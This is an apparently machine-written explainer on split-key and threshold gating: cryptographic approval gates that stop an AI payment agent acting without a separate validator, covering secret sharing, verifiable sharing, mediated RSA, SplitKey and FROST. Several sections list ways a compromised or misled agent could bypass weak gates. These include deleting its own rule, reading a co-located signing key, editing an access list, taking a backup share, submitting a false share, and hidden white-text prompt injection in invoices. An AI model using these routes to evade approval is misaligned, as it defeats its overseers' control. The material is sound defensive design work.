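# Split-key and threshold gating: actions that cannot take effect without a separate validator's share

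## What it means for an action to depend on a second party's approval

In split-key gating, one part of a system can request an action but cannot carry it out alone. A second part holds something the action needs, such as a signing key, a piece of a key or an unlocking code, and supplies it only after checking the request. Threshold gating uses more holders, and the action goes ahead once a set number of them, such as any three out of five, have supplied their pieces. Most modern versions use cryptography, but the best-known example uses padlocks and metal keys.

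### The two-person rule

The Minuteman is an American nuclear missile that the Air Force keeps in underground silos. Two officers in a buried capsule control ten of them, and neither can launch one alone. The US National Park Service's *Missileers*, an article on the Cold War crews, describes the routine. At the start of a shift, each officer fastened a personal padlock to the red metal box that held the two launch keys, so the box opened only when both officers unlocked it. If a launch order came and both agreed after checking its codes that it was authentic, they opened the box, took a key each, and turned the keys at the same moment in two switches that one person could not reach together. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* puts the switches 12 feet apart. Without the same-moment rule, that distance would not stop an officer who had both keys from turning one, walking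 across the capsule and turning the other.

Turning both keys was not enough for a launch. A second "vote" had to come from another control center or an airborne command post, and in later years the crew also had to enter an unlock code. Launches still require outside agreement. A serving crew commander told Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper for the American armed forces, that crews in other capsules would stop him and his partner if they went rogue.

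The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *two-person control* as requiring each of the two people to be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task at hand. The presence of a second person is therefore not enough. Padlocks can guarantee that a second person takes part, but whether that person also exercises judgement depends on what they know and can see. Even the missile crews had only a narrow judgement to make. Only the President could authorize a launch, and the officers decided whether the order was genuine without judging whether it was wise.

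### Keys, codes and signatures

A program that controls a computer can press every button on it at once, so 12 feet of floor between two buttons would not stop it. The separation has to come from secrets that one machine holds and another does not. Four terms from cryptography are enough to understand how this works.

A key is a value that sets how a cryptographic algorithm operates. By NIST's definition, whoever knows the key can carry out or reverse an operation that others cannot. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, which NIST's *hash function* entry compares to a fingerprint. The string depends on the whole message, and nobody can feasibly find two messages that produce the same string.

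A message authentication code (MAC) is a checksum that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver holds the same key, repeats the computation and compares the results. A match shows that the message is intact and came from someone with the key. It does not show which key holder made the code, since the receiver could have made it too. For this reason, a MAC does not provide non-repudiation, according to one of the definitions under NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)*.

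A digital signature removes that ambiguity by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures and hands out a public key that can check signatures but cannot make them. In practice the signer hashes the message first and signs the hash. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, the receiver gets proof of the message's origin and proof that nobody has altered it, and the signer cannot later deny having signed.

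An intruder who breaks into a device that checks MACs gets a key that can forge approvals. If the device checks signatures instead, the intruder gets only the public key, which anyone may have.

### An invoice for 5,000 euros

Suppose a company handles supplier bills with a software agent, a program that uses a language model to operate other programs. An invoice for 5,000 euros arrives, and the agent writes a payment order specifying the amount, the account and the invoice. The agent is the proposer, the component that requests an action.

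The agent sends the order to the validator, which in this example is a program on a separate machine. The validator compares the order with the company's purchase records and with the account number that the supplier originally registered. If everything matches, it hashes the order and signs the hash with a private key that never leaves its machine. The agent attaches the signature to the order and forwards both to the bank. The bank is called the effector because it produces the effect, in this case the payment. It hashes the order itself, checks the signature with the validator's public key, and moves the money only if the signature is valid. The term "gate" refers to this whole arrangement.

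The agent passes the approval to the bank, which is safe because changing even one digit of the account number would change the hash, and the signature would no longer match.

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory divide an AI agent's work in much the same way. The language model may only propose actions, and it must choose them from a finite list of types. A checker that is not a language model then applies a fixed function to the action, its parameters and the context (who is asking, in which session, with which permissions), and the function returns either "allow" or "deny". A trusted adapter turns an allowed proposal into a real command. Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that if the checker works correctly and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause an action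 that the function denies. Their design needs no signature, because the checker and the adapter belong to one trusted core. A signature is useful when the effector is somewhere else, as a bank is, and has to verify from the message alone that the validator approved.

### Taking the validator away

Many systems have an approval step, but in many of them the action could take effect without it. A test for this assumes that the proposer fully controls its own machine, including all the code, every stored password and every message it has ever received, and that the validator was disconnected before the request existed. If any sequence of moves open to the proposer still produces the effect, then the effect does not depend on the validator, regardless of what the system diagram shows.

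The assumption of full control is harsh, but it covers an intruder who has taken over the agent, an agent misled by a fraudulent document, and a bug that skips a step. This is convenient because nobody has to estimate how likely each case is.

Now suppose that the validator is gone and the 5,000 euros leave the account anyway. Either the money went through the bank's signature check or it went around it, perhaps on a company card whose number the agent had on file. If it went through the check, the bank either insisted on a signature or let the order pass without one. If the bank insisted, the signature came either from the validator or from somebody else. And if it came from the validator, the validator must have made it earlier, for a different payment or for a previous round of the same one. That exhausts the possibilities, and ruling out each of them gives a condition:

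1. The effector refuses to act without the validator's contribution.
2. Nobody else can forge that contribution.
3. The contribution is valid for this one action and no other.
4. No other route leads to the same effect.

The same test also shows a drawback of refusal. While the validator is unplugged, the bank doesn't pay legitimate invoices either, so the supplier has to wait.

Unforgeability is an old requirement. In their tutorial paper of 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket: whoever presents it thereby proves a right of access to the object it names. Such a ticket could still fail the condition that comes after it on the list. It names an object, and an agent with a ticket for the company's bank account could pay anyone any amount from it. The validator's signature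 has to name the payment itself, and it has to work once. (In the missile capsule the same-moment rule does part of this job, since an officer cannot bank a turn of the key for later.)

The absence of other routes is the hardest condition to establish because it concerns everything outside the gate. Security engineers call the corresponding principle complete mediation. Bhattarai and Vu state it in its usual form, that every security-relevant operation must pass through an enforcement point independent of the constrained program. Mathematics is of little help in checking this, so someone has to list the ways money can leave the company, such as cards, direct debits, a forgotten account at a second bank, and a junior accountant who pays whatever the agent requests by email.

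A system can meet all four conditions and still pay a fraudster. If the validator signs every order it receives, payments depend entirely on its approval, but that approval doesn't prevent fraud. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which means that forbidden actions do not happen, from overall safety, which also covers harm that people do with actions they are allowed to take. In their example, a user with permission to send email can send harmful email. The test with the unplugged validator concerns only authorization security.

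### Arrangements that resemble a gate

Suppose the agent's own program contains a rule that it pays nothing above 1,000 euros until a manager has clicked "approve". If the agent has full control of its machine, it can delete the rule, and the bank, which doesn't know about the rule, will still pay. The rule is therefore not a gate, although it looks like one in daily use. Requiring a signature doesn't fix this if the code that applies the rule also signs the orders with a key stored on the same machine. The bank will reject unsigned orders, but the agent can read the key and forge approval for any order it likes.

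If the agent is a language model, the rule may be only a sentence in its instructions, and an attacker can get around it without taking over the machine. Bhattarai and Vu describe a document, which could as easily be an invoice, containing commands in white text on a white background that the model can read but a human can't see. They argue that training cannot fully prevent such attacks, because the model receives trusted instructions and untrusted documents as one stream of text, and any mark that distinguishes a command is itself text that an attacker can write. Their theorem, for which they only sketch a proof, concludes that some attacking text will succeed with a probability above zero, which could be very small, and they accept that training lowers the rate of successful attacks. Even this modest result is enough for a bank deciding what to rely on. The argument also applies to a second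 language model that guards the first, if both read the same text. With its own machine and signing key, the guard would be a real validator by the test above, but the same invoice might fool it.

An alert sent after the fact is easier to distinguish from required approval. Suppose the bank texts the finance director whenever more than 1,000 euros leave the account. The payment goes through even if the director, or just the director's phone, is unavailable, so the effector again acts without approval. Alerts can still deter people and help to recover money. A trickier variant holds each payment for a day and cancels it if the director objects. An attentive director may well stop a fraud this way, but the payment still doesn't depend on the director's approval, because it goes through after a day if the director is missing.

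With an access list, the bank does refuse, but the agent may be able to change the list. Suppose the bank keeps a list of who may release payments from the company's account, and the validator is on it but the agent is not. Saltzer and Schroeder call this an access control list. An administrator at the company can edit it. If the administrator's password is somewhere on the agent's machine, the agent can add itself to the list and release the 5,000 euros without the bank breaking its rules. This violates the condition that no other route exists, because editing the list is a route. Saltzer and Schroeder call this arrangement hierarchical control: another authorization governs the record of each authorization, up through a tree, and whoever is at the top can release any payment in two steps. If the agent has no path to the administrator, the list holds against the agent, but the administrator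 can still pay alone.

Signatures have the same problem. The bank has to store the validator's public key in some record, and anyone who can replace that key can appoint a new validator. The remedy in both cases is to make changes to the record also require a contribution from the validator or another party outside the proposer's control.

Redundant voting looks the most like a threshold gate but has the opposite purpose. Engineers run three computers on the same task and act on whatever two of them agree on, so that the work continues when one breaks down. Suppose the validator and two copies of the agent vote on the invoice this way. If the validator is unplugged, the two copies still form a majority and the bank pays. The effector acts without the validator, as the designers intended. The same two-of-three rule makes a working gate if the agent has one vote and two separate validators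 have the other two. The agent then cannot pay alone, and honest invoices still get paid while one of the validators is out of order.

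## Splitting a secret so that no one party can use it

In the invoice example, the validator holds a complete signing key, and the agent can only ask for signatures. Another way to build the gate is to split a single key for the company's account between the agent and the validator. The bank checks one ordinary signature, which neither party can produce with its part alone.

A good split leaves someone who holds one part of the key with as many possible keys to try as someone who holds none. Cutting the key in half fails this test. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, but someone who knows the first 64 bits has only 2^64 left to try, which is feasible for a well-funded attacker.

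### Two numbers that add up to the secret

The usual methods work modulo a prime number. Working modulo 17 means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again. Suppose the key is 11. (Real keys are far longer, and the prime is correspondingly larger.) The dealer, who splits the key, picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 15, and subtracts it from the key to get −4, which is 13 modulo 17. The agent gets 15 and the validator gets 13. Adding the two shares gives 28, which is 11 modulo 17, the original key. In general, a key s is split into shares a and b so that s = a + b modulo a prime p.

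The agent's share, 15, came from a random draw that didn't depend on the key, so the agent has learned nothing about the key. The validator's share, 13, did depend on the key, but each of the 17 candidate keys would have produced 13 for exactly one draw of a. Every draw was equally likely, so the validator has learned nothing about the key either. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. More computing power doesn't help, because neither share alone contains any information about the key.

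The method extends to any number of holders. The dealer draws all the parts but one at random, then chooses the last so that the parts sum to the secret. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) uses this method as a building block for more complicated rules about who can recover the secret. When the method is used on its own, losing any one part makes the secret unrecoverable.

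### A line through two points

Often a company would rather have spares, so that any three of five people are enough. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a textbook puzzle about doing this with padlocks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Every group of five must be unable to open at least one lock. Two different groups of five can't be blocked by the same lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open the cabinet. There are 462 ways to choose five people from eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist needs a key to the lock for every group of five that excludes them, which makes 252 keys.

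Shamir replaced the locks with a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and one point doesn't. So for a 2-of-3 threshold, where any two of three holders suffice, the dealer draws a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret and whose slope is random. With secret 11 and slope 5, again modulo 17, the line is f(x) = 11 + 5x. The shares are its heights at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 16
- f(2) = 21, which is 4
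- f(3) = 26, which is 9

A line rises by the same amount at every step, so its height at 0 is f(1) minus that amount, or 2·f(1) − f(2). The first two holders calculate 2·16 − 4 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17.

The first holder knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 16, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 15, and so on up to a secret of 16 and a slope of 0. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any of the 17 slopes, so all the secrets remain equally likely. If the dealer had refused to use slope 0 because a flat line looked unsafe, the first holder could rule out 16 as the secret.

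For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n threshold uses a polynomial of degree k − 1 (its highest power of x). *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a NIST bulletin, gives a 3-of-5 example: secret 6, polynomial 6 + 9x + 8x², modulo 11. Working out the five shares gives 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9. The third share happens to equal the secret, but its holder cannot tell this from the share alone.

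Each share is no longer than the secret, and the dealer can add a holder by calculating one more point. The mathematician George Blakley found a different scheme in the same year. According to the summary of his *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys*, the secret is a point in space and each share is a hyperplane (the equivalent of a flat plane in any number of dimensions) through that point.

### Two out of three can leave the validator out

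Shamir proposed thresholds because he worried that requiring everyone's consent would give each member of a group a veto and let any one of them paralyse the rest. A gate, however, is supposed to give the validator a veto. A product that promises "two of three parties must approve" may not do this, because the other two parties could approve an action without the validator.

Suppose the agent holds one of the three shares above (16), the validator holds another (4), and the company keeps the third (9) as a backup in case something breaks. If the agent obtains the backup share, it can recover the key without breaking any cryptography, even with the validator unplugged. It calculates 3·16 − 9 = 39, which is 5 modulo 17. This is twice the secret, because the line takes two steps between 1 and 3. The number whose double is 5 modulo 17 is 11, so the key is 11. A backup share also tends to be stored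 where nobody is judging invoices, such as in a file in the company's cloud storage, and the agent may well have the password.

The same thing happens with any k-of-n threshold where k is smaller than n, because removing any one holder leaves at least k others.

The company can specify what it wants with an access structure, which lists every combination of holders whose shares are enough to use the secret. For the split above, the list is agent with validator, agent with backup, validator with backup, and all three. A share is mandatory if every combination permitted for ordinary use includes it. This split has no mandatory share, because no holder appears in every combination.

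Unequal shares can make one party's participation necessary. In Shamir's example, a company president gets three points on the curve, each vice-president gets two and every other executive gets one, with a threshold of three. If the validator gets two points, the agent and the backup get one each, and the threshold is still three, then the agent and the backup together fall short, and every sufficient combination includes the validator. But the backup can now replace only the agent, so if the validator's machine is destroyed, the key is lost.

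Weights also can't express every rule about who may recover a secret. Suppose that A and B together should be able to recover it, and so should C and D, but no other pair. Benaloh and Leichter prove that no weighting achieves this. Since A and B together reach the threshold, whichever of them has more shares must hold at least half the threshold. The same is true of C and D. The larger shareholders from the two pairs can therefore recover the secret together, which the rule forbids.

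### Splitting the validator's part again

Benaloh and Leichter solve this by writing the rule as a formula of "and", "or" and "at least k of", then splitting the secret step by step along it. At each "and", the dealer uses fresh random numbers to split the value into parts that add up to it. At each "or", the dealer gives both sides the same value, and at each "at least k of", the dealer splits the value using a polynomial.

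The invoice gate requires the agent and either the validator or at least two of three recovery holders, who might be company directors. The dealer first splits the key into 15 for the agent and 13 for the validator, as before. The dealer then shares the 13 among the directors as a separate secret, using the line 13 + 6x, which gives them 2, 8 and 14. This second split does not include the agent's 15.

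If the validator's machine fails, the first two directors can recover its share by calculating 2·2 − 8 = −4, which is 13 modulo 17, and set up a new validator. But they can also give that share to the agent, which then has the whole key without the validator's approval. The validator's share is therefore required in ordinary use, but the company has to trust that no two directors will side with the agent. Without the agent, all three directors together know only the validator's share, so the key could still be any of 17 values.

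After a recovery, each director who saw the 13 can stand in for the validator alone until the company replaces the parts. The agent's part, the 15, has no backup in this scheme. If the directors held shares of it as well, any two of them could sign payments without the agent or the validator.

### False shares and dishonest dealers

So far every holder has handed in the share they received. *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) showed that a holder can profit from lying. Suppose the agent holds 16 and the validator holds 4, with arithmetic modulo 17. When they pool their shares, the agent announces 7. The validator calculates 2·7 − 4 = 10 and takes that as the key. The agent has now heard the validator's 4, so it calculates 2·16 − 4 and gets the real key, 11. The agent didn't need to know the key beforehand to do this, because adding 8 to its own share always shifts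 the result by −1.

Tompa and Woll's remedy is to place each holder's point at a random, secret position instead of at 1, 2 or 3, and to use a much larger prime. A liar then can't control the recovered number, which almost always falls outside the range of possible secrets and so exposes the lie. With 17 possible secrets and a threshold of two, any prime above 16,002 keeps the chance of an undetected lie below one in a thousand. But detection comes too late, because the liar has already heard the other share. To address this, Tompa and Woll hide the secret at a random place in a sequence of dummies, which the holders open one at a time, so the liar has to guess when to cheat. With 100 places, the guess succeeds about one time in a hundred.

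The dealer may cheat or have a bug. If the dealer gives the backup 10 instead of 9, the agent and the validator still recover 11, but the agent and the backup get 2, and the validator and the backup get 9. Nobody notices until they need the backup. Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, remarks that a dealer who trusted the holders would hardly bother to split the secret, and that a dealer who does split it should expect some of them to distrust the dealer in return.

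Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check a share on receiving it. In *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Feldman, 1987), the dealer publishes disguised versions of the numbers that define the line, here 11 and 5. The dealer can disguise each number by using it as an exponent. With 8 as the base, and keeping only remainders after division by 103, 11 becomes 8^11 = 23 and 5 becomes 8^5 = 14. These values suit the example because the powers of 8 then repeat after exactly 17 steps. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the holder at position i can check that 23·14^i leaves the same remainder as 8 raised to the share.

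| Holder | Share | 8 to the power of the share | Value from the published numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 16 | 13 | 23·14 = 13 |
| Validator | 4 | 79 | 23·14² = 79 |
| Backup | 9 | 76 | 23·14³ = 76 |
| Backup with a false share | 10 | 93 | 23·14³ = 76 |

The check in the last row catches the bad share on the day the dealer hands it out. It also catches the agent's false 7, since 8^7 is 72 and the published numbers give 13. The check works only if all the holders see the same published numbers, so Feldman assumes a broadcast that reaches everyone.

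Publishing these numbers gives up perfect secrecy. In this toy example, anyone can find the secret by trying the 17 powers of 8 until one matches the published 23. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. The secrecy now depends on the assumption that it is hard. Feldman's full protocol uses as the secret only certain bits of the line's starting value, which are about as hard to guess from the published number as the whole value is to compute.

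Unlike Feldman's scheme, Pedersen's hides the secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The dealer mixes a second random number into every published value, using a second base whose logarithm relative to the first nobody knows. Every candidate secret is then consistent with the published values for some choice of that number, so they reveal nothing about which one is correct. But a dealer who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could pass off bad shares, which is impossible under Feldman's scheme.

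No scheme of this kind can both hide the secret from an agent with unlimited time and prevent even an all-powerful dealer from making a bad share pass. Pedersen's argument, applied to two holders, is that the agent could search for a number that would pass the validator's check. If even an all-powerful dealer can't make a bad share pass, then any number that passes leads to the true secret, and an agent with unlimited time will find one. The choice between these guarantees matters less for a signing key. In many signature schemes the public key is a known number raised to the power of the private key, so the bank already has what Feldman's dealer publishes.

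*Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* says that later work usually assumes that a majority of the holders are honest, because a corrupt recipient then can't stop an honest dealer from sharing a secret. With only an agent and a single validator, one corrupt party removes that majority, so a hostile agent might stall the set-up by rejecting good shares. Checking the shares can't reveal whether the dealer kept a copy of the key. Pedersen also gives a procedure for the holders to create a shared secret without a dealer, so that nobody knows it at the start.

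### Putting the parts back together

To use a split key, somebody has to join the parts. Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share, and a signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque, and destroys the key. He pointed out that the device contains no secrets between uses, so it needs no protection against inspection. It does need protection against tampering, because if somebody alters it to keep the key after three executives approve one cheque, it can sign later cheques without their cards.

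Whichever machine joins the agent's and the validator's shares has the whole key from then on and can pay anyone by itself. If the agent's machine joins them, the validator sends its share, 13, for the first legitimate invoice, and the agent can keep making payments even if the validator is unplugged the next day. Joining the shares on the validator's machine or on a third machine would give that machine the same power.

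The validator's share of the key is the same number for every payment and contains no information about the invoice. Once a machine joins it with the other shares, that machine can use the key to authorize any payment order, whereas a signature on an order is valid only for that order. Using a new key for each payment would limit the damage to one payment, but the machine could still choose which one.

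Vault, HashiCorp's server program for storing other software's passwords and keys, starts up "sealed", unable to read its own data, according to the company's documentation page *Seal/Unseal*. By default, several people each enter a share, and once there are enough shares the server rebuilds an unseal key, which gives it access to everything else. It then stays unsealed until somebody seals it again, the server restarts, or its storage fails beyond recovery. A few operations, such as creating a new all-powerful access token, require the shares again. Ordinary requests do not, so after start-up the protection depends on the server's own access rules.

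That is a reasonable design for a server that has to answer requests around the clock, and secret sharing also suits a secret that people need only once, such as the key to a sealed archive. Secret sharing controls who can obtain a secret, but it cannot make a validator approve each payment if the payments all use the same key. Brandão and colleagues therefore describe it as protection for secrets that are not in use. For keys in regular use, they point to threshold cryptography, in which each holder uses its share of the key to calculate a share of the signature, and the key itself never has to exist in one place.

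## Signing together without ever assembling the key

In threshold cryptography, each holder's piece of the signature is different for every message, so the validator has to take part in every payment.

### An exponent in two parts

The secret key in RSA, one of the most widely used signature schemes, is easy to split. An RSA public key consists of a modulus n, which is the product of two large primes, and an exponent e. To sign a message m, the owner raises it to a secret power d and keeps the remainder after division by n. Raising that signature to the power e recovers m, so anyone with the public key can check it. Multiplying two powers of m adds their exponents, so if d = a + b, then m^a times m^b is the signature m^d.

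Suppose n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27, and the agent holds 17 while the validator holds 10. They sign the message 2 like this:

- The validator calculates 2^10 = 1,024, which is 34 modulo 55, and sends it to the agent.
- The agent calculates 2^17 = 131,072, which is 7.
- The agent multiplies 34 by 7 and gets 238, which is 18. This is the signature.
- The bank calculates 18³ = 5,832, which is 2, and accepts.

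The agent received 34, not 10, so it has to come back for the next payment.

Real RSA needs much larger numbers, because anyone can factor 55 into 5 and 11 and work out d. The toy modulus is so small that 3^10 also comes out as 34, so the validator's answer for message 2 would complete a signature on message 3 as well. With a modulus of 2,048 bits or more, such coincidences practically never happen. But even with a larger modulus, the agent could still multiply signatures to make new ones. Here it can square the signature 18 to get 324, which is 49 modulo 55, and 49 is a valid signature on 4, a message the validator never saw. Real systems therefore hash the message and pad the hash to roughly the length of the modulus in a fixed format. The product of two padded hashes almost never has that format.

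Boneh, Ding and colleagues (2001), in *A Method for Fast Revocation of Public Key Certificates and Security Capabilities*, call the split version mediated RSA. They wanted to revoke an employee's signing powers immediately. The usual method was to publish a list of cancelled certificates, which other people's software might download only once a week or once a month. In mediated RSA, an online server called the mediator holds half of each employee's exponent. When the company fires Alice, an administrator adds her to the mediator's list, the mediator stops answering her requests, and she can't sign anything from then on. She also can't open encrypted email already waiting for her, because decryption uses the same split exponent. Signatures she completed earlier remain valid.

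An intruder who takes over the mediator can restore revoked users' powers, but can't sign for anyone without that person's half of the key. In the basic version, the authority that creates the keys sees each key whole. Boneh and colleagues present this as useful to a company that wants to read a former employee's files, but it also lets the authority sign alone. They point to protocols for creating the key jointly, so that nobody sees all of it.

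The table gives milliseconds per signature, measured on PCs of the time. The "shortcut" is a standard way to speed up RSA by calculating with the two primes separately.

| Client and key size | Ordinary RSA with the shortcut | Ordinary RSA without it | Mediated RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 1,024 bits | 7.2 | 21.2 | 31.2 |
| Fast, 2,048 bits | 42.8 | 144.7 | 178.3 |
| Slow, 1,024 bits | 14.3 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
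| Slow, 2,048 bits | 85.7 | 297.7 | 335.6 |

At 2,048 bits, mediated RSA took about four times as long as ordinary RSA with the shortcut that uses the primes. Most of the difference came from losing that shortcut. Neither party may have the primes, because whoever has them can calculate the whole private exponent. Communication took only 5.5 milliseconds.

The mediator receives a hash and looks up Alice's name on a list, so it decides whether she may sign but not what she may sign. A validator that checks invoices would have to receive the payment order itself and calculate the hash from it. The rest of the protocol could stay the same.

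### A phone, a PIN and a server

Smart-ID, a service for logging in and signing documents in the Baltic states, uses a two-party RSA scheme called SplitKey. *SplitKey* (Laud, Pankova and colleagues, 2026), a filing to NIST by the scheme's makers, gives a figure of 3.7 million active users in a region of 6.1 million people.

SplitKey is designed on the assumption that a thief may copy the data on a phone. If the phone stored its part of the key encrypted under a four-digit PIN, a thief with a copy could try all 10,000 PINs and recognise the right one. Buldas, Kalu and colleagues, in *Server-Supported RSA Signatures for Mobile Devices*, describe how SplitKey avoids this by storing nothing on the phone that a guess could be checked against.

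The phone and the server each create their own RSA key. Suppose the phone's key is the one above, with modulus 55 and secret exponent 27. The phone calculates 17 from the PIN and a stored random string, sends the remaining 10 to the server, and deletes both 27 and 17. The server's own key has modulus 391 and secret exponent 235. The public modulus is the product of the two moduli, 55 · 391 = 21,505.

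To sign the message 2, the user types the PIN, and the phone recovers 17 and sends 2^17, which is 7 modulo 55. The server multiplies this by its own value, 34, to get 18 modulo 55, and checks that 18³ is 2 modulo 55. If a wrong PIN had produced 20 instead of 17, the phone would have sent 1 and the server would have got 34, whose cube is 34 modulo 55, not 2. The server counts such failures and blocks the account after a fixed number of them. If the check succeeds, the server signs the message with its own key, which gives 246 modulo 391. The combined signature is 6,893, the only number below 21,505 that leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 55 and 246 when divided by 391. Its cube is 2 modulo 21,505, so it verifies as an ordinary RSA signature.

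A thief who copies the phone's storage gets only the random string. Every PIN turns that string into a plausible exponent, and only the server can check which exponent is correct.

A thief who copies the phone's working memory during a signature may get the phone's part of the key. To detect this, the phone and the server agree on a new random string with every signature, and the next request has to include it. Once the thief has signed something, the owner's phone holds an outdated string. When the phone next sends a request, the server receives a correct key part with the wrong string, which indicates that two copies exist, and blocks the account. Until then the thief can sign freely, so Buldas and colleagues suggest that phones send dummy requests at regular intervals to limit that time. Their original proof gave no guarantee for many signings running at once. Snetkov, Vakarjuk and Laud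 set out to provide one in *Universally Composable Server-Supported Signatures for Smartphones* (2024).

None of this helps against malicious software that controls the phone. In *SplitKey*, a talk at a NIST workshop, Laud (2026) explains that the server learns what to sign from the phone, that the phone's side alone decides to sign, and that an attacker who takes it over can sign anything. Buldas and colleagues found the same weakness in every design they compared, including smart cards, because such software can swap the hash before signing. SplitKey passes the test from the beginning of this subject, since it can't produce a signature if the server is unplugged. But its server only checks who is asking and has no independent way to see the document. That is reasonable when the phone's owner is entitled to decide what to sign, but it would be a poor way to restrain an agent that may itself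 be untrustworthy.

### FROST in two rounds

Schnorr signatures are even easier to split, because the formula only adds secrets and multiplies them by public numbers. With the numbers from Feldman's scheme (powers of 8 modulo 103, exponents modulo 17), the secret key is s = 11 and the public key is 8^11 = 23. To sign, the owner picks a random number r, calculates R = 8^r, and hashes R, the public key and the message into a number c, the challenge. The signature consists of R and z = r + c·s. The bank checks that 8^z equals R · 23^c. The random r conceals the key, so it must stay secret too, because anyone who knew r could solve for s.

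FROST splits both s and r among several signers. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it with Shamir shares and a coordinator, which relays messages and adds up the signers' results. The coordinator needs no share, and the agent's machine can do the job.

In round one, each signer i picks two random numbers, d_i and e_i, keeps them secret, and sends the coordinator 8^(d_i) and 8^(e_i). These two values are called commitments because they fix d_i and e_i without revealing them. Signers can do this before any invoice exists.

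In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. This is when the validator reads the payment order and decides. If it approves, it returns its partial signature:

z_i = d_i + ρ_i·e_i + λ_i·s_i·c

- d_i and e_i are the secret random numbers from round one.
- ρ_i (rho) is the binding factor, a hash of the group's public key, the message, all the commitments and the signer's own number.
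- λ_i (lambda) is the weight that Shamir's method gives to this signer's share.
- s_i is the signer's share of the key.
- c is the challenge, calculated as in an ordinary Schnorr signature. R is now the product of all the first commitments and all the second ones, each of the latter raised to its signer's ρ_i.

The agent and the validator from the earlier 2-of-3 split hold the shares 16 and 4, with weights 2 and −1. Suppose the hashes give 4 and 7 as binding factors and 6 as the challenge:

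| Signer | d_i | e_i | ρ_i | λ_i | s_i | Partial signature modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 3 + 20 + 192 = 215, which is 11 |
| Validator | 6 | 2 | 7 | −1 | 4 | 6 + 14 − 24 = −4, which is 13 |

The coordinator adds 11 and 13 to get z = 24, which is 7. The commitments combine to R = 76. The bank calculates 8^7 = 72 and 76 · 23^6 = 72, and accepts. Nobody calculated the key, 11, at any point. (As before, the agent and the backup could also sign without the validator.)

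The second random number and the binding factor are there to stop forgeries across sessions. In some earlier schemes, an attacker could open many signings at once and combine the answers into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. The best attack that Crites and Stewart mention in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* works with about 180 simultaneous sessions. In FROST, every answer depends on the message and on everyone's commitments, so answers from different sessions can't be combined this way.

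Signers must never use the same d_i and e_i twice. If the validator answered three times with the same pair, the agent would generally be able to solve three equations for the three unknowns, one of which is the validator's share.

The coordinator can use public numbers to check each partial signature and find out who sent a bad one, but it can't repair the signature, because everyone chosen for a session has to complete it honestly. A signer can therefore block a payment by sending nonsense or by not answering. The gate is meant to let the validator block payments, and an agent that stalls only delays its own request.

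Existing, unmodified software for Ed25519, a common form of Schnorr signature, can check signatures from one version of FROST. The FROST specification is an informational document from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, not a standard.

### Why ECDSA is harder to split

Many systems, including Bitcoin for most of its history, use a different signature called ECDSA. Its central formula is

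s = (h + r·x) / k

where h is the hash of the message, x is the private key, k is a random number used once, and r is a public number calculated from k. Dividing by k means multiplying by its inverse, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. The formula therefore multiplies two secrets, x and the inverse of k, and both have to stay split.

If the agent and the validator each hold one part of both secrets, the product is (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂), where the w's add up to the inverse of k. The agent can calculate w₁x₁ alone, and the validator can calculate w₂x₂. The mixed terms, w₁x₂ and w₂x₁, each combine one number from each party, so the parties need a way to turn each of these products into a sum. Suppose the agent has 5 and the validator has 3, and they work modulo 17. Each should end up with a random-looking number, and the two numbers should add up to 15, without either party revealing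 its 5 or 3 to the other.

Paillier encryption makes this possible because it lets people add encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by one they know, without decrypting anything. The agent encrypts 5 with its own key and sends the result. The validator multiplies it by 3, subtracts a random number, say 11, and sends it back. The agent decrypts the reply to get 4, and the validator keeps 11. Paillier works modulo a far larger number than the signature scheme does, so each side also has to prove that its inputs lie in the right range. Leaving out such a check can let one party learn the whole key.

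Oblivious transfer can do the same job. One party offers two numbers and the other takes one, without revealing which it took or learning anything about the number it left. The agent's 5 is 101 in binary. The validator picks three random numbers, 7, 12 and 4, and makes three offers: 7 or 7 + 3, 12 or 12 + 6, and 4 or 4 + 12. Starting from the last binary digit, the agent takes the sum where its digit is 1 and the plain random number where it is 0. It gets 10, 12 and 16, which add up to 38, or 4 modulo 17. The validator's random numbers add up to 23, or 6 modulo 17, and it keeps −6, which is 11 modulo 17. The two results, 4 and 11, again add up to 15. This method usually takes less computation than Paillier but requires sending more data.

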